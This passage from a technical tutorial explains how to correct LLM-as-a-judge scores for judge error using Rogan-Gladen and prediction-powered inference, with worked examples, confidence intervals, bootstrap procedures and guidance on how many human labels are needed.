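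3. Write down the comparison to make, the method, and the smallest difference that matters.
4. Run the chosen version and model A on the final set once, and report the result whatever it is.

Only one comparison uses the final set, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. However, splitting 300 questions into two sets of 150 raises the margin of error from about 5 points to 7, and the smallest detectable difference from 7.2 points to 10.2. Using 100 questions for development and 200 for the final test lowers the margin to 6.2 points but makes the choice of version less reliable.

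If the chosen version does badly on the final set and the developer then tries to improve the model, those questions have started to influence it. They can still serve as development questions, but the next final test needs new ones.

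## Correcting the score for the judge's errors

The judge passed 72% of B's answers and 66% of A's, but people passed 70% of B's and 68% of A's in the human-labelled sample. The evaluator can use that sample to correct both scores. In this example, the usual methods all reduce B's lead from six points to two, although their confidence intervals differ a lot. One common shortcut, correcting both models with the same error rates, makes the lead larger.

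### From true accuracy to the judge's score and back

A judge's passes are a mixture of right answers that it correctly passed and wrong answers that it let through. If $\theta$ is the model's true accuracy, $Se$ the judge's sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity, the expected pass rate is

$$p = \theta\,Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp)$$

For B, the right answers contribute 70% × 91.4% = 64% and the wrong ones 30% × 26.7% = 8%, which add up to the judge's 72%. Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives

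$$p = (1-Sp) + J\theta$$

where $J$ is Youden's J. A model that got everything wrong would still score 26.7% with this judge, and each point of true accuracy would add only 0.65 points to the score. To undo this, subtract the floor and divide by the slope:

$$\hat\theta_{RG} = \frac{\hat p + \widehat{Sp} - 1}{\hat J}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With each model's own table, it gives (0.72 + 0.733 − 1) / 0.648 = 70.0% for B and (0.66 + 0.875 − 1) / 0.787 = 68.0% for A.

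Dividing by $J$ stretches the score back to its true scale, but it stretches the random error too. If the $m$ labelled answers are separate from the $n$ answers being scored, and $m_1$ of them are right and $m_0$ wrong, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{RG}) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

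The first term comes from the choice of questions, and the other two come from estimating specificity and sensitivity on small samples. For B, the three are about equal. Even if the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, dividing by $J$ would widen B's margin of error from 5.1 points to 7.8. Estimating those rates from 100 labelled answers widens it to 12.9.

Lee and colleagues recommend this estimate with an interval adjusted in the same way as the Agresti–Coull interval. For B, the interval runs from 55.9% to 82.8%. They tested the method in simulations with 1,000 judged answers, 200 labelled ones and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The adjusted interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at all 21 accuracies they tried. The interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies where the judge's errors cancelled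 out. On Chatbot Arena votes about six older models, the adjusted intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

Their method for choosing which answers to label helps less than it may seem to. The interval is shortest when the ratio of wrong to right answers in the labelled sample is about

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-Sp}{1-Se}}$$

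For B, this means 41 wrong answers and 59 right ones instead of the 30 and 70 that a random draw produced. The margin would shrink only from 12.9 points to 12.7. The evaluator also can't know which answers are wrong until people have marked them, and deliberately including more wrong answers would make the sample unsuitable for methods that need a random one.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the labelled answers, then subtracts that difference from the judge's overall score:

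$$\hat\theta_{PPI} = \hat p - (\hat p_L - \bar y_L)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the judge's pass rate on all 300 answers, $\hat p_L$ is its pass rate on the 100 labelled ones, and $\bar y_L$ is the human pass rate on those 100. For B, the judge's pass rate on the labelled answers was two points above the human rate, so the corrected score is 72 − (72 − 70) = 70%.

The same formula can also be read as the human score, adjusted for luck in which questions people labelled. Suppose the judge had passed 75% of the labelled answers but 72% of all 300. The labelled questions would then probably be a little easier for B than the rest, so the human score should come down. Plain PPI lowers it by the full three points. That is too much if the judge is unreliable, because part of the difference is then noise in the judge's marks.

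Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight $\lambda$ to control the size of this adjustment:

$$\hat\theta_{PPI++} = \bar y_L + \lambda(\hat p - \hat p_L)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is plain PPI, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the judge and reports the human score. For pass/fail marks, the best weight is the share of the judge's passes that are right, minus the share of its fails that are right. People passed 64 of the 72 labelled answers from B that the judge passed, and 6 of the 28 that it failed, so

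$$\lambda = \frac{64}{72} - \frac{6}{28} = 0.67$$

A useless judge would have a weight near zero. (Papers and software usually compare the labelled answers with the unlabelled ones instead of with all 300. The result is the same, but the weight for B is then 0.45.)

PPI needs the labelled answers to be a random sample because it assumes that the judge's average error is the same on them as on the rest. If people had marked only the answers that looked doubtful, the judge might have been six points too generous on those. PPI would then subtract all six points from B's score and report 66%. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that newer versions of PPI allow labels chosen in response to earlier results, but these versions need their own formulas.

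### The corrected scores for A and B

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that Rogan-Gladen is the PPI++ formula with $\lambda = 1/J$, provided the error rates come from the model's own labelled answers. For B that weight is 1.54, more than twice the best value. In the example, the judge passed exactly 72% of both the labelled answers and the full set, so every weight gives 70.0%. In real results the two pass rates would rarely match exactly, so the methods would usually give slightly different scores.

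Their margins of error differ even in the example. The table shows approximate 95% margins for B when the 100 labelled answers are drawn from the 300 and when they are answers to other questions of the same kind.

| Method | B's score | Labels among the 300 | Separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncorrected | 72.0% | 5.1 points | 5.1 points |
| Human labels alone | 70.0% | 9.0 points | 9.0 points |
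| Rogan-Gladen | 70.0% | 9.8 points | 12.9 points |
| PPI | 70.0% | 7.9 points | 8.9 points |
| PPI++ | 70.0% | 7.6 points | 7.4 points |

The uncorrected margin is the smallest because it leaves out the judge's errors. If B's true accuracy is 70%, the uncorrected 95% interval contains it about 88% of the time. Rogan-Gladen does worse than ignoring the judge. PPI++ gives B an interval of 62.4% to 77.6%, and A's corrected interval is 60.9% to 75.1%.

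Calculating an interval for B's lead also requires comparing the human marks for the two models on each question. Suppose people's marks differed on 20 of the 100 labelled questions, 11 in B's favour and 9 in A's, and the judge never misjudged both answers to the same question. Applying PPI++ to the question-by-question differences then gives a lead of 2.0 points, with an interval of −6.3 to 10.3. The uncorrected interval, 1.0 to 11.0, excluded zero, but the corrected one includes it, so the result no longer shows that B is better.

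The judge's marks contribute little to this result. The human labels alone would give a margin of error of 8.8 points, compared with 8.3 for PPI++. Plain PPI would give 9.3, which is worse than not using the judge. Comparing the models on the same questions removes the effect of shared difficulty, which the judge could partly detect, but leaves the judge's errors on both models. Even if people labelled all 600 answers, the margin would be about five points, so 300 questions can't establish a two-point lead.

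Correction doesn't always bring a score closer to the truth. B's uncorrected score has a typical error of about 3.3 points, from a two-point bias and sampling error, while its PPI++ score has a typical error of 3.9. Correction does reduce the typical error of the lead, from 4.7 points to 4.2, because the judge's errors on the two models add up to a larger bias. An evaluator can't choose to correct only when the bias is large, because the size of the bias has to be estimated from the labels.

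### Using one model's table for both

Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to measure the judge's errors on one model and reuse them for the next. With a shared table, the specificity cancels out of the comparison and the corrected lead is just the raw lead divided by $J$:

$$\hat\theta_B - \hat\theta_A = \frac{\hat p_B - \hat p_A}{J}$$

As long as $J$ is positive, a shared correction therefore never shrinks a lead or changes which model is ahead. Here are the results for the running example.

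| Table used | A | B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 72.0% | 6.0 points |
| A's table for both | 68.0% | 75.6% | 7.6 points |
| B's table for both | 60.7% | 70.0% | 9.3 points |
| Each model's own table | 68.0% | 70.0% | 2.0 points |

With A's table, the interval for B's lead is roughly 1.1 to 14.1 points, so the evaluator would report a significant result that is further from the human marks than no correction at all. The judge let through 27% of B's wrong answers, but A's table says that it lets through only 12.5%. The correction therefore counts many of B's undeserved passes as deserved. Fiedler's formula for the error in B's score is

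$$\frac{\theta_B\,(Se_B - Se_A) - (1-\theta_B)(Sp_B - Sp_A)}{J_A}$$

which comes to 5.6 points, nearly all of it from specificity.

Fiedler found the same problem with real answers. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The answer key supplied the true labels. A random third of the questions served as the labelled sample and the rest as the test. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points ahead of Qwen 2.5 according to the answer key.

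| Method | Gemma 3's lead, Mistral Large as judge | 95% interval | Gemma 3's lead, Gemma 4 as judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 | −11.5 | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's table for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, own tables | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 | −6.6 | −64.1 to 34.6 |
| PPI++, own labels | 14.2 | 9.0 to 19.5 | 13.3 | 8.2 to 18.5 |

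The raw scores already had the wrong model ahead. The shared correction made that false lead 2.6 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.9 times as large with Gemma 4, and both intervals still excluded zero. Both judges passed about 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers but 98% or 99% of Qwen's. (Gemma 4 was therefore harsher on its own family, the opposite of self-preference.)

PPI++ ranked the right model first, but it estimated the lead at about 14 points, and its intervals missed the true value. An unlucky split is a plausible reason. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, which come from the same random third of the questions in both columns. If Gemma 3 happened to do unusually well on those questions, the estimate would be too high for both judges. So the two overestimates aren't independent evidence against the method.

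The judges in this test were unusually poor. For Gemma 3's biology answers, $J$ was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, partly because a model can reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. A judge with a reference answer should do much better. But the shared correction also failed on the mathematics questions, where $J$ was between 0.40 and 0.67. The two models performed almost equally well, yet a shared table put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both differences were significant.

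Fiedler recommends comparing $J$ between the models before sharing a table, and treating the difference as a strong warning if its interval excludes zero. But the interval included zero on the mathematics questions, and it also includes zero for A and B (−0.08 to 0.36), so the evaluator would not have been warned against sharing a table in either case. A shared table is easier to defend for two versions of the same model, because their mistakes are likely to be similar. In other cases, it's safer to label some answers from each model.

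A judge's estimate of one model's lead over another can be accurate even when both scores are wrong. On MMLU-Pro's law questions, the judge Mistral Large put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points before correction, almost exactly the true lead of 2.6. But it had scored both models about 39 points too high, and these errors cancelled when one score was subtracted from the other.

### False positives despite high agreement

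Researchers often check that a judge agrees well with people, then run ordinary significance tests on its marks. This can make two equally accurate models appear significantly different, even when agreement is good by common standards, as it is for A and B, with kappas of 0.77 and 0.66. If both models were really right 69% of the time and the judge kept the error rates shown in the tables for each, it would give A about 66.8% and B about 71.4%. That gap would be significant about 43% of the time with 300 questions and practically every time with 3,000.

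Arawjo simulated a judge that favoured one of two equally good systems, and measured how often the comparison wrongly found a difference between them. This false-positive rate should have been 5%. For pass/fail marks, it fell as kappa rose, but was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. For ratings on a five-point scale, it was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually called "almost perfect", and fell back to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

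The error rate peaks at high agreement because reducing a judge's noise raises its agreement with people and also makes a small bias easier for the significance test to detect. The risk goes away only when the bias does. The simulated judges had biases built in, so 37% isn't the error rate to expect from a typical judge with a kappa of 0.81. The rate stayed at 5% for judges that made the same errors on both systems, but an evaluator can't tell from kappa which kind of judge they have.

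Arawjo also gives an example with real data, in which six AI judges scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. On a labelled sample, their average score agreed with trained raters' scores with a weighted kappa of 0.66. An ordinary test on the AI scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). With a PPI correction based on 30 human-labelled essays per topic, the p-value was 0.31. Across 300 different draws of those essays, the corrected test was significant 5% of the time.

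Arawjo built PPI versions of nine standard significance tests, including the t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and ran each on about 2,000 simulated settings with no true difference. Their false-positive rates stayed close to 5%. For pass/fail marks, the study validated only two of the nine, Welch's t-test and the paired t-test. Arawjo's software has no PPI version of McNemar's test, so the evaluator of A and B would replace it with the PPI version of the paired t-test. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead uses the Rogan-Gladen approach. It estimates the judge's error rates on a small labelled set and uses them in a test with a controlled false-positive rate.

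### Which estimate to prefer

Researchers who recommend Rogan-Gladen and those who recommend PPI++ mostly agree on the mathematics but disagree about where the human labels will come from.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on random labels in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that for pass/fail marks PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest variance possible without further assumptions. In their simulations, Rogan-Gladen also had more bias and less efficient intervals. *PPI++* claims that the tuned method is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone.

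Lee and colleagues accept that Rogan-Gladen can have higher variance, but prefer it because it works when the labelled answers and the scored answers differ in accuracy. Suppose the labels for B came from an older, easier test on which B answered 85% of the questions correctly, and the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity on both tests. Rogan-Gladen would still give 70.0% on average, while PPI would give 75.3%. PPI++ would give 81.0% because it puts more weight on the old human score.

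This advantage depends on the judge's error rates staying the same, which is doubtful when the questions change. Mistakes on easy questions may be more obvious, which would make the judge's specificity higher on the old test than on the new one. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting within each group and then averaging. That helps if the evaluator knows what affects the judge, but it also divides a small labelled sample into smaller ones.

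*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes a third option. It estimates the model's accuracy and the judge's error rates together, by maximum likelihood, while keeping each error rate within a plausible range computed from the labelled sample. This reduces the variance but adds some bias. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the unrestricted methods, and up to about 30% lower when the researchers also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence. A 9% reduction is about what 10% more labels would achieve. The method uses the labelled data twice, once to set the ranges and once to fit the model, and the paper's theory doesn't cover this, so the method is harder to trust for a confidence interval than for a single best estimate.

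| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | The labelled answers are a random sample of the model's answers |
| PPI and PPI++ | The same |
| Rogan-Gladen | The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled and the scored answers |
| Constrained maximum likelihood | The labelled answers are a random sample, and the judge's true error rates lie within or close to the chosen ranges |

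PPI++ is the better choice if people labelled a random subset of the answers being scored, as they did for A and B. The assumptions behind both PPI++ and Rogan-Gladen then hold, and PPI++ gives a narrower interval. Rogan-Gladen makes sense when the only labels are for answers from an earlier test or another model, but the evaluator then relies on an assumption that they can't check with those labels. PPI++ doesn't avoid this problem. Fiedler shows that when the labelled answers come from a different model, the only weight that removes the bias is $1/J$, which turns PPI++ into Rogan-Gladen.

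### How many human labels a judge is worth

The variance of PPI++ depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks. With $m$ human labels among $n$ judged answers, the result is as precise as a larger number of human labels would be on their own:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)}$$

For B, $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so 100 human labels and 300 judge marks give about as precise a score as 141 human labels alone. For A, where the judge is more accurate, the equivalent is about 167 human labels. For B's lead over A, $\rho^2$ is only 0.16, so the equivalent is 112. The judge therefore saves a fair amount of human labeling on the individual scores but very little on the comparison.

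The table shows how B's margin of error would change with the number of labelled answers.

| Answers labelled, out of 300 | Equivalent human labels | Margin, human labels alone | Margin, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 49 | 16.4 points | 12.8 points |
| 50 | 79 | 12.7 points | 10.1 points |
| 100 | 141 | 9.0 points | 7.6 points |
| 200 | 234 | 6.4 points | 5.9 points |
| 300 | 300 | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |

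Adding questions that only the judge marks also helps. With 100 human labels, 1,000 questions would reduce B's margin to 7.0 points, but no number of questions could reduce it below 6.7.

Based on simulations with 1,000 judged items, Arawjo suggests aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, which made each human label about as informative as one and a half labels used without the judge. For pass/fail marks, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. If $\rho^2$ is below 0.2, the judge adds so little that the evaluator may as well use the human labels alone. The judge's $\rho^2$ is above 0.4 for both individual scores but below 0.2 for the difference between A and B.

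Lee and colleagues are more pessimistic because they ask the same question about the Rogan-Gladen correction. With unlimited judge marks and equal sensitivity and specificity, the correction beats the human labels alone only if both are at least 85% for a model that is right half the time, 87% for one right 70% of the time, and 93% for one right 90% of the time. They report in a conference poster that none of the judges they measured on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although stronger judges came closer.

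That limit comes more from how the score is estimated than from the judges. If a judge has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the model it grades is right half the time, then with unlimited judge marks, 100 human labels give the precision of about 156 under PPI++ but only 56 under Rogan-Gladen. Judges also have difficulty being accurate on Chatbot Arena, because the labels there are visitors' preferences, which people often disagree about.

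### Redrawing the questions and the labels together

The interval formulas assume independent questions and a reasonably large sample. The bootstrap can handle more complicated designs, but it has to redraw the labelled sample as well as the test questions. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) describes the general method. For A and B, the method could run as follows.

1. Separate the 100 labelled questions from the 200 unlabelled ones.
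2. Draw 100 labelled questions at random with replacement. Keep all four marks for each one (the judge's and the people's, for both models).
3. Draw 200 unlabelled questions in the same way, keeping the judge's marks for both models.
4. Recalculate the whole correction on the redrawn data, and record A's score, B's score and the difference.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of each set of results.

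If the questions come from shared templates or passages, the evaluator should draw whole groups. If the judge marked each answer several times, the evaluator should average those marks first. Fiedler warns that counting repeated marks as separate questions gives PPI++ too large a weight.

A common mistake is to calculate the judge's error rates once and redraw only the test questions. This treats the error rates as exactly known, so B's Rogan-Gladen margin would come out at 7.8 points instead of the correct 9.8.

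The bootstrap can become unreliable when the labelled sample contains few wrong answers. If only five of the 100 were wrong, some redraws would contain one or two, and the estimated specificity would jump between 0% and 100%. Rogan-Gladen divides by $J$, so its estimate becomes unstable when $J$ is close to zero. For Gemma 3's biology answers, Fiedler's bootstrap interval ran from 0% to 100%. PPI++ is much more stable because its weight shrinks as the judge gets worse, but it still provides little information about errors that are rare in the sample.

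### When no correction will help

The most common obstacle is having too few human labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per model, and the accompanying software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that PPI++ relies heavily on the small labelled sample even with unlimited judge marks. It estimates both the human average and the weight from those labels, so it is guaranteed to do no worse than human labels alone only when there are enough of them. Arawjo's version pulls the weight towards a more stable value, which makes small samples safer but loses a little precision when the judge is very good.

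Prediction-powered inference (PPI) gives too narrow an interval when the judge and the people agree on every answer in a small labelled sample. If they agree on all 30 answers, for example, PPI treats the judge as perfect, although the judge could still be wrong on about one answer in ten. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial answers to each model's labelled sample, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails, and saying so in the report.

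When $J$ is close to zero, the judge's marks contain almost no information, and no formula can make up for that. Choosing whichever estimate gives the most convenient answer makes the result even less reliable. The evaluator can improve the judge and test it on new labels, or report the human score with its wider interval.

A correction can only bring the judge's score into line with the human marks. If the graders misread the rubric, the corrected score will contain their mistakes. If someone tuned the judge's prompt on the labelled answers, the correction will be too small. The correction also doesn't remove any inflation from leaked questions.
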